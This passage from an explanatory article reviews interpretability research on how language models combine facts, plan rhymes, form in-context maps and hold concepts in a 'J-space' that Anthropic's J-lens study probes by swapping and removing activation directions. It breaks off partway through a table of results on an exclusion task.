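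Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failures occur because the bridge entity has two roles. Learning who Russ's spouse is trains the model to produce the word "Hay", while learning where Hay was born trains it to use "Hay" as an input. The representation it learns for producing the name may not work when the name is an input. The researchers say they can't explain why a real fact should help. Perhaps the model sees Scala in so many contexts during pretraining that it forms a representation that works in both roles, whereas a few invented sentences about Hay are not varied enough. If so, a model must learn to use a name in many ways before the name becomes a reusable abstraction.

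### Two-step reasoning in newer models

Newer models can combine facts much better, at least when the prompt contains them. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning turned off. Each question followed a chain of facts taken from Wikidata, a public database.

| Where the model finds the facts | Accuracy on shorter chains | Accuracy on longer chains |
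|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, under invented names | at least 94% up to three steps | 29% for Kimi at six steps, chance level for the others |
| In memory only | 37–64% at two steps | at most 12% from four steps |

The models had learned every individual fact in the memory test, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. When the prompt also gave the facts under their real names, models could use both memory and the prompt, and accuracy at six steps was between 36 and 71 percent. The low score from memory could still overstate how well models combine facts, since they may answer some questions about real entities by association.

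Scale alone doesn't remove the difficulty. In another part of the study, which used artificial networks of facts, accuracy fell sharply when a question needed a second step. The same pattern appeared in 12 other models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters.

The high scores for short chains in the prompt look like a real improvement. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported that language models tended to guess at random when a prompt mixed the relevant premises with distracting ones. The prompts in *ImplicitHop* contained 16 irrelevant chains, but the models still followed the right one. Guo and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer on an artificial version of their task. It guessed for a long time and then suddenly reached 100 percent accuracy, so a failure at one point in training doesn't prove that a model can't learn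 the skill.

Pretraining on a moderate scale may not be enough to develop this ability, though. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens of text. In the test, the models were given the birth years of three people, told which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. The best models were right about 50 percent of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. The models in *ImplicitHop* differ from these in size, data and post-training, so the comparison can't show which factor explains the different results.

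### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Rofin and colleagues showed that next-token training can lead a model to prepare information it will need several words later. Lindsey and colleagues used rhyme to test whether a commercial model uses such information. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit".

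Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the line's last word changed. The same intervention had no effect at other positions. They also report that the planned word influenced how the model wrote the rest of the line. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may sometimes choose its rhyme only at the end.

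In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran a simpler test on 14 open models. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from the vector at the line break. In larger models, these probes did much better than probes at the first word of the new line. In ordinary prose, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced vectors with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. For instance, they took vectors from a line ending in "fear" and inserted them into a run whose first line ended in "fright". If the inserted vectors controlled the rhyme, the second line should end in a word like "appear". They replaced the vectors either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when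 they replaced the vectors at every layer.

| Model | Replacement at the last word | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B depended on the information at the line break. The other models relied on the original rhyming word, which they can attend to from any later position. Information about the rhyme at the line break may therefore be an unused by-product of attending to that word.

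In Gemma 3 27B, control of the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break partway through the computation. Replacing the vector at the last word changed the rhyme in early layers but had much less effect from around layer 30 of 62. Replacing the vector at the line break began to work at about the same depth and was most effective in layer 33, where it succeeded 63 percent of the time. Ma and Rui traced the shift to five attention heads. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, while changing randomly chosen heads never did. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 percent between pairs.

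Gemma 3 27B is probably not the only open model that works this way. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that interventions at the line break can change the rhyme in the smaller Gemma 2 9B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. How Google designs or trains the Gemma models may matter more than model size.

A representation of the rhyme is also weaker evidence of planning than a representation of the word. Ma and Rui's intervention changed which sound the line ended with, so it could have changed a constraint such as "rhyme with fear" without changing any planned word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also examines whether the earlier words in the line lead up to the rhyme, which is another element of planning. In Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, activating features for a new rhyme produced that rhyme about 40 percent of the time, though even without intervention the largest model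 rhymed correctly only about 60 percent of the time. The researchers then kept the words a model had written while the features were activated, but stopped activating them before the last word. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 percent of cases, a figure somewhat inflated by the choice of examples, so the earlier words had evidently done little to prepare for the new rhyme.

### Maps that models form but cannot apply

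A model can also learn a structure from its prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on an invisible grid, so that "city" might be next to "wing". The prompt listed the words in the order that a random walk across the grid visited them. The researchers tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI.

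As the walk continued, the models' vectors for neighbouring words grew more alike. One of the measures the researchers used was:

E = (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words) / (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of words)

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between the vectors for words i and j. A low value means that words close together on the grid have similar vectors. The models had therefore formed something like a map of the grid from a list of words whose usual meanings couldn't have helped.

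The models reliably chose a neighbouring word when they had to continue the walk, but they struggled when the walk appeared in a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. Only a few tokens separated the walk from the reply, and the maps were about equally good in both cases.

Earlier researchers had found that a map can appear in a model's vectors before the model's predictions become accurate, so some of the gap might have been a delay. Lepori and colleagues therefore tried longer walks. More exposure had let models use the map for the original task, but they still struggled with the slightly different task of answering in a reply.

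In a second experiment, the models received up to ten examples of a new rule, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it on the grid, and then had to apply the rule to another word. On the smaller grid, with 16 words, they were right about 40 percent of the time for the simpler rules, and most other results were worse. Some models exceeded 75 percent on the same grid when the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, so applying the rule was not the main obstacle.

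One reason may be that the vectors for the words reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples of the rule than they had during the walk. A transformer computes a new vector each time a word appears, so a map that exists at one point in the text doesn't automatically carry over to a later one. Lepori and colleagues also tested leading commercial models that write out their reasoning. These models had some success on the task but were still unreliable.

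### Findings that establish presence, use and flexible use

The experiments in this section support different claims about what a model represents:

| Representation | Present | Used | Used flexibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme at the line break in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B (Ma and Rui) | Yes | No sign of use | No evidence |
| Map of a word grid (Lepori and colleagues) | Yes | Probably, to continue the walk | Rarely |
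| Rhyme at the line break in Gemma 3 27B (Ma and Rui) | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Texas in the Dallas question (Lindsey and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Tested only by swapping in other places |
| Variables in the ABA puzzle (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for new tokens |

The variables in the ABA puzzle come closest to passing all three tests, because the same representation works for arbitrary tokens. Yang and colleagues also examined analogies between strings of letters, in which each letter moves forwards or backwards in the alphabet, and verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. They found the same sequence of three stages in both. The heads that mattered for the ABA puzzle tended to matter for the letter strings too, but they overlapped little with the heads that mattered for verbal analogies. The models seem to have several mechanisms that work in a similar way, rather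 than one for all abstract patterns, much as Othello-GPT has many narrow rules for the same game.

The best evidence that models use facts flexibly comes from an experiment by Balesni and colleagues, in which models combined facts about invented people with what they knew about real programming languages. The models answered about one question in five correctly. To do so, a model had to apply what it knew about a language such as Scala to a person it had only just learned about. The experiment didn't locate the bridge entity (the language) inside the model, but the model could hardly have answered without some internal equivalent of it.

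## Experiments on what a model can report and reason with

The experiments on state capitals, rhymes and word grids each examined how a model does one kind of task, so they couldn't show whether a model keeps information in a common form that many later computations can use. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a large set of experiments on this question in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their starting point was that people can put their conscious thoughts into words. They searched for representations that a model could put into words if the situation called for it, then tested whether the model also reasons with them.

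Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. All three models are post-trained, but the researchers found the same kind of structure in a base model too.

### How the J-lens works

The researchers' method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words a vector inside the model makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. A small change to the vector at one layer and position passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position. Because attention carries information forward, the change also alters the final vectors at later positions. If the change is small enough, these effects are proportional to it, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe them. For example, if the entry in the matrix's first row and third column is 2, raising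 the third entry of the vector by 0.01 raises the first entry of the final vector by about 0.02.

The Jacobian for a single text reflects whatever the model is doing in that text. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the representation of a spider should make "8" more likely, but in a text about gardening it probably wouldn't. Across many texts, its most consistent effect should be to make the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. To isolate such general tendencies, the researchers averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 texts that resembled pretraining data:

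J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over all texts and all positions t and t′, with t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the final vector at the same or a later position. Each layer has its own matrix J(ℓ). To read a vector h, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and treat the result as if it were a final vector, applying the model's usual rescaling step and the fixed matrix W that scores tokens:

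readout = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The readout ranks every token in the vocabulary. Each row of the product W J(ℓ) is a direction corresponding to one token, called that token's J-lens vector. The researchers use these vectors to strengthen, remove or exchange concepts inside the model.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies W directly to vectors from earlier layers. This assumes that a concept has the same direction throughout the model, which is roughly true in late layers but not in earlier ones. In one two-step question with the answer "red", the J-lens readout showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it produced meaningless fragments at earlier layers. The tuned lens uses formulas trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. It showed "red" from a little over a third of the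 way through the model and mostly missed "Mars". The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token but the best at finding intermediate steps, and swapping its vectors changed the model's answers most often.

### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its vectors have entries, and by combining enough J-lens vectors one can produce any vector at all. It would therefore mean nothing to say that a vector is a combination of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues instead define the J-space as the set of vectors that a few J-lens vectors can produce with weights of zero or more:

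a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

They usually set k no higher than 25, about the number of J-lens vectors they found to be meaningfully active at once. Any vector inside the model can be split into its J-space part, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activity, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

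The readouts were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they switched to the token the model was about to produce. The experiments on reasoning therefore concern the layers in between.

### Changing what the model reports

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the readout. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, this rules out the possibility that the J-space only records what the model is doing without affecting it.

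However, a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to say a word, so adding the vector for "Rugby" just before the answer might have directly caused the model to say it. Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and asked it to report anything it detected. They added the J-lens vector for "lightning" only while the model was reading the question. The model later named lightning as the implanted thought, but the edit didn't make it say "lightning" earlier in its reply. Across many concepts, the model correctly reported the implanted one in most trials.

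### Swapping a spider for an ant

A model might be able to report a concept without using it to reach conclusions. While Sonnet 4.5 processed the sentence about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the readouts at intermediate layers. To test whether the model used it, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" J-lens vectors the model's own vector contained, and exchanged the two amounts. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are these J-lens vectors, and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse, which separates the two amounts even though the vectors may overlap. Then:

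c = V⁺h

h(new) = h + V(c(swapped) − c)

For example, if c were (3, 0.2), meaning 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the edit would change it to (0.2, 3) and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers made this swap at every position in the sentence and let the computation continue. The model's most likely answer changed from "8" to "6".

Across a set of similar questions, exchanging the intermediate concept, such as the animal, took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than exchanging the answer, such as the number of legs. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the J-lens vector for "ant" contained a little of "6", and the edit therefore supplied the answer directly, both exchanges should start to work at the same depth.

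The set contained 50 questions that each combined two facts. The researchers replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category and counted a success only if the answer that fitted the new concept became the most likely output. The edit worked in 54 percent of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The spider example is therefore fairly typical, although the edit also failed in many trials.

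The intermediate concept doesn't have to be in the same language as the answer. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the readouts, and replacing "big" with "long" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long". In a rhyming couplet, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning".

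Arithmetic requires more steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readouts from Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top in that order through successive layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers replaced 21 with 63, which made 133 much more likely, consistent with 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. Replacing 42 with 63 instead made 70 much more likely, because only the final addition remained. The effect of inserting 63 therefore depended on which step it replaced. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

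### Comparing the J-space with the rest of a representation

These edits show that the J-space affects the model's answers, but not that it matters more than the other 90 percent of the model's activity. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues needed representations of the intermediate concepts that didn't come from the J-lens. For China, for example, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a part inside the J-space, which typically explained 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a part outside it. They then swapped concepts on 90 two-step questions, using only one of the two parts at a time.

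They ran a similar test in which the model had to think of an item of some kind, such as a sport. They counted a success if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers exchanged | Success in changing the reported item | Success in changing the two-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
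| The rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

On the two-step questions, swapping the small J-space part worked as well as swapping the J-lens vectors. Swapping the much larger remainder worked less than half as often. Even this effect could have depended on the J-space, because later layers might have used the edited remainder to rebuild the new concept in the J-space. To test this, the researchers repeated the remainder swap while holding the relevant J-space contents at their original values, and the success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent.

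This is good evidence that the model's answers to such questions depend mainly on the J-space, but it doesn't show that the rest contributes nothing. Holding the J-space fixed keeps the original concept active there, so the two parts conflict, and the model's answers usually match the J-space. In an unedited model the two parts agree, and both may contribute.

### One representation for many questions

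If a model keeps a concept in one shared form, the same edit to it should change the model's answers to many questions about that concept. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 several prompts about France and used the same edit each time to replace "France" with "China". The model then answered that the capital was Beijing, the language Chinese and the continent Asia. Anthropic argues that at most one answer would have changed if the model kept a separate copy of the concept for each question.

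The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four items and four kinds of question in each category. The researchers swapped each item for each of the other three in its category and tested every swap with all four kinds of question, which gave 192 trials. The answer that fitted the new item became the most likely output in 76 trials (40 percent), and in 101 (53 percent) when they doubled the strength of the edit.

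The results varied greatly between categories. At normal strength, the edit worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. It worked in some of the trials with months but rarely with animals. When it failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original item.

Failures were most common when the original item's J-lens vector was only weakly present before the edit, and this presence was weakest for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, which would make the J-space less general than the country results suggest. Alternatively, the J-lens vectors for number words may not match the directions the model uses for small numbers, which would be a flaw in the method. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so the evidence that one representation serves many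 purposes is strong for countries but much weaker for the other categories.

The model's weights offer some independent support. In the intermediate layers, MLPs responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. They responded no more strongly to the output directions of individual neurons than to random directions. The researchers also identified the 1 percent of attention heads in these layers that best copied J-lens vectors from one position to another. With these heads switched off, the model reported an implanted thought 9 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce the rate. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads.

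### Information that the model uses without the J-space

A model has to use the fact that a passage is in Spanish to continue it, name its language, or think of an author who wrote in that language. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this fact in the same way for each task. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each with several tasks, and swapped the name of the passage's language for another across the tokens of the question. The table shows the results of swapping "Spanish" for "French".

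| Task | Normal response | Response after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage, and the model still noticed it. Across the eight passages, the edit changed the answers to the first three kinds of question on almost every trial but had little effect on the other two tasks. Yet the name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all five tasks. A J-lens readout therefore has the same limitation as a successful probe: it can show that a concept is present even when the model isn't using it for the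 task.

The model may have been able to continue the passage because it could still attend to the Spanish words, which the edit left in place. To name an author, it had to identify the language from those words and then recall an author associated with that language. The J-space seems to matter for this kind of inference.

In another experiment, the relevant information was sometimes missing from the J-space. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. In one passage, Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the researchers asked for the line length, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readouts at 20 positions. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at more positions than before, although the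 model never stated a number.

The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks did not move. This alone is weak evidence, because swapping two concepts does almost nothing if neither is present. The count appeared in the J-space when the model had to state it or work with it, but not when the model used it to break a line, and this difference is more informative. The results were similar across 11 passages.

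Gurnee and colleagues call tasks automatic if they don't depend on the J-space and flexible if they do. They admit that they can't predict which group a new task will belong to, and they suggest using independence from the J-space to define automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, it would be trivially true that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. The claim is informative only when there is some other reason to call a task automatic. Continuing a passage is clearly automatic because the model was trained to do it throughout pretraining, but many other tasks are harder to classify.

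### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed whatever was in the J-space, without choosing particular concepts. At each position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the model's activity along them across a range of layers. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that they wouldn't simply prevent the model from saying its answer. A heavier version covered more layers.

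The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less at most positions. The ones that changed tended to depend on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of the botanist a species was named after.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested the model on fourteen tasks. Its performance barely changed on five: answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether sentences are grammatical. On seven others, Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, answering two-step questions, translating and writing sonnets.

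The remaining two tasks used the same mathematical word problems, but the model answered immediately in one and wrote out its working first in the other. Removing the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its working. The researchers attribute this to the model having to keep intermediate results in the J-space when it works silently, whereas written results stay available in the text.

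The results don't divide neatly into reasoning and routine processing. Performance fell on trivia questions, which often require only one fact, but held up on multiple-choice exams. The unaffected tasks all let the model choose from a few options or copy an answer from the text, while the badly affected ones required it to produce words that weren't in the text. Removing J-lens vectors might therefore make it harder for the model to produce an answer, whether or not reaching that answer takes several steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model could still continue ordinary text and write out mathematical working fairly well. Still, this possibility makes the results on the fourteen tasks weaker evidence about reasoning than the results of the more precise experiments that swapped concepts.

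### Whether the method guarantees the result

The J-lens is designed to find words that a model might say, so it will produce a list of words whatever the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues also accept that one would expect some relationship between these words and what the model reports. Their other findings might therefore be by-products of the method too.

This is partly true. J-lens vectors are directions that affect the model's output on average, so edits along them should be more likely to change answers than edits along directions chosen for other reasons. This makes the difference between the J-space part and the rest of a representation somewhat less surprising. The method also can't establish that models reason mainly in words, because each of its directions belongs to a token, so it can't find a concept that no combination of tokens expresses.

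But the method doesn't guarantee the results on reasoning. The J-lens vector for "ant" makes the model more likely to output "ant", yet inserting it changed the answer to a question about the number of legs to "6", so later layers must have used the vector as information about the animal. In the arithmetic problem, inserting 63 likewise favoured 133 or 70, depending on the step, rather than 63 itself. The definition of the J-lens also doesn't imply that one edit would change the author given in a model's answer but leave its fluent Spanish intact.

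### Neel Nanda's replication

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, so the basic findings don't seem to depend on how Anthropic trains its models.

Nanda already suspected that models had some kind of working memory for intermediate results. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2, for example, a model would naturally compute 7 first, and one layer can pass that result to the next only through the residual stream. He was less sure why the directions for intermediate results should be related to the words a model outputs, and he suggests an explanation based on the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

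Earlier research indicates that a model retrieves many facts about Jordan, including "basketball" and "Chicago", as soon as it has processed his name, before it is clear which fact it will need. Many later computations might use "basketball", so it would be efficient for the model to represent it with one consistent direction. One of those uses is outputting the word, so the direction that makes the model likely to output "basketball" should resemble the one it uses internally. This would also explain why the J-lens has to consider later positions, since "basketball" is unlikely to come immediately after "Jordan" but likely to appear soon after. Versions of the J-lens that considered only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

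Nanda also considered how a model could appear to take two steps without doing so. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might represent champagne as generally French and, at the same time, represent that the question calls for a capital. Adding the two could give "Paris" without the model producing "France" as an intermediate answer. Alternatively, the directions for "France" and "Paris" might be similar, so that changing one partly changes the other.

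He thinks the timing evidence counts against both explanations. If they were right, exchanging the country should work about as well as exchanging the capital, but in the relevant layers of Anthropic's models, exchanging the country worked better. On some of the questions he examined in Qwen, however, the two exchanges worked about equally well, so the explanations could still be right in those cases.

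Nanda found a task with an arbitrary choice more convincing. The researchers showed a model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. Before it answered, words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the readouts, depending on the outcome. When the researchers swapped these two strategies, the model's choice reversed. Nanda could find no good alternative explanation, and "switch" would indeed have meant choosing A if the last choice had been B.

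He thinks some of the more specific claims about the J-space may have other explanations or may not hold for other models. He regards the J-lens as an approximate way of reading a model's working memory, and expects it to miss some concepts and wrongly indicate others. These errors probably matter more for interventions than for readouts, because removing a J-lens vector may remove only part of a concept and disturb something else. He also points out that if a concept passes between only two specialised parts of a model, they don't need a shared direction, and the J-lens might not find it. He takes no firm position on whether the J-space resembles the brain's global workspace.

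### Concepts that no single token expresses

Each J-lens vector corresponds to a single token, which is the method's most obvious limitation. If a model splits "photosynthesis" into several tokens, the J-lens can show only a fragment such as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues think this explains some of their failed exchanges.

They therefore tried a variant called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stopped just before the word would naturally appear. They averaged the model's vectors at the end of these passages and adjusted the average to pick out what distinguished that word from the others. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template-lens vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors of the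 two names' first fragments did not change the answer in this way.

On two-step questions, the J-lens became much less effective as the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps before it. The concepts it can find also depend on which words the researchers choose in advance.

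Reading out longer words doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that three concepts are active, but not that eight is the number of legs a spider has. The researchers think the model may organise its concepts into relations or assign them roles that a list of words can't show. The variables in the ABA puzzle are a possible example, because any token can fill the role "same as the first item".

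## Tests borrowed from research on conscious access

Nobody can observe another person's awareness directly, so researchers rely on tests that people pass only, or mainly, when they have conscious access to certain information. Similar tests could help check the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues defined by its connection to words the model might say. If the J-space works like conscious access in people, it should also have properties that the J-lens wasn't designed to find, such as limited capacity.

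Dehaene and Naccache discussed the study with the Anthropic team before publication and suggested several tests, some of which the team adapted and ran. Since they also helped develop global workspace theory, they aren't disinterested judges of the results.

### Ignition

According to global workspace theory, information enters the workspace suddenly. When someone just manages to see a faint image, activity in the prefrontal cortex and many connected areas rises sharply about a quarter of a second later and then sustains itself, which neuroscientists call ignition. A slightly fainter image produces activity only in specialised areas, and that activity soon dies away. At the threshold of visibility, the same image can produce the strong response on some trials and the weak one on others, with little in between.

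Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by giving Claude ambiguous words. They blended the input vectors for the names of two countries, A and B:

blend = (1 − α)B + αA

They used 16 pairs of countries and put each blend into 40 sentences, such as one about a place that someone's sister wanted to visit. They then raised α gradually from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the model's vector had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. If h(α) is the vector for a given blend, this share is:

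share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. A layer that merely passed on the mixture would give a share of about 0.3 when α was 0.3.

The early layers behaved roughly like this, but from about 38 percent of the way through the model, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a particular value of α. J-lens readouts become meaningful at about the same depth. The measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that the model's processing changes there. The jump became sharp somewhat earlier in the J-space than in the whole vector.

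This is an all-or-none choice between two interpretations, but Dehaene and Naccache don't think it fully demonstrates ignition. They had proposed showing a model an image at different contrasts to see whether its J-space representation switches on at a threshold. The blended names test which of two countries wins, not whether a weak signal enters the J-space. Any system that sorts its inputs into categories might show a similar jump, even without a workspace.

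The model's responses to the most ambiguous blends also fell into two groups, but for a different reason than in the brain. A person's response can vary even when the image stays the same, whereas a transformer computes essentially the same vectors each time it receives the same input. The variation in the model's responses must therefore have come from differences between the sentences and pairs of countries.

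### Capacity and competition between tasks

People can typically hold only three or four items in working memory. Dehaene and Naccache describe the human workspace as an even narrower bottleneck, limited to one representation at a time. This would explain why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume, and why attending to one task can delay awareness of another by hundreds of milliseconds.

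To estimate the capacity of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the model's vectors from J-lens vectors, adding more until another one improved the match no more than a random direction would. The median number was about 25 in the intermediate layers. Several J-lens vectors can belong to one idea, however. After the model had read only the word "shark", the readout also contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". The median therefore doesn't establish that the model's capacity is much larger than a person's.

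They therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and checked, at each comma, which of these words ranked in the top 25 of the readout at any intermediate layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read appeared, however long the list grew, and only one or two appeared at any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. The J-space seemed to contain the category rather than a memory of each item.

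Words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them if the list kept to one category, but when a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space may contain something closer to one state of mind than to 25 separate items.

The comparison with human memory is loose, however. Someone who loses a phone number from working memory can't look back at it unless they wrote it down, whereas a transformer's attention can retrieve information from any earlier word. The model can therefore use more than the six words in the readout. The J-lens may also miss ideas that have no single-token name, as Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research and Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities point out in another of the commentaries that Anthropic published with the study.

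A more direct test of limited capacity is whether two tasks interfere with each other. Sonnet 4.5 can keep a concept in the J-space while writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the readouts. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared at successive layers.

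The model could also hold two concepts at the same token position, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding another concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss of performance as moderate and say it's unclear whether the model's limits resemble people's. The interference suggests that the tasks share some limited resource, but that resource isn't necessarily room in the J-space. The model might also be less reliable at following more complicated instructions.

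### Bridging a gap in time

In classical conditioning, an animal or person learns that one event predicts another, for example that a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye. If the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, people can learn to blink in advance without being aware of the connection. In trace conditioning, there is a gap between the two events. According to Dehaene and Naccache, a gap of one or two seconds makes conscious access necessary, because the learner has to keep the first event active in memory until the second arrives. The test doesn't rely on verbal reports, so it also works with animals.

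Jack Lindsey, who supervised Anthropic's study, suggested an equivalent for language models. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results that Dehaene and Naccache describe, removing J-space content made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

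They consider this approach very promising but give no figures. A longer gap probably makes the task harder, and removing J-space content may hurt performance more on any hard task. A comparison with an equally difficult task that has no gap would help rule out difficulty as the explanation.

Unlike an animal in a conditioning experiment, a transformer doesn't have to keep "violin" active, because it can attend to the word again at the end of the sequence. Removing J-space content might have made it harder for the model to find the right word or recall what follows from it. That would still be a failure to use information across a gap, but not necessarily a failure to maintain it.

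### Avoiding a response

Psychologists also use exclusion tasks, in which a person must resist an automatic response. For example, a screen briefly flashes the word "table", and the participant then has to complete "ta___" with a different word. Participants who consciously saw "table" can avoid it, while those who processed it without awareness may be more likely than usual to write it. Both groups have taken in the word, but only the first can use that information to control the response.

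Gurnee and colleagues adapted the idea by giving Claude passages that implied a concept without naming it. One passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which together imply France. They asked the model either to name the concept or to name something else in the same category, such as another country. They then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept from either the early or the late part of the intermediate layers. Dehaene and Naccache report these results:

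| Where the researchers removed the concept | Effect when the model had to name it | Effect when the model had to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
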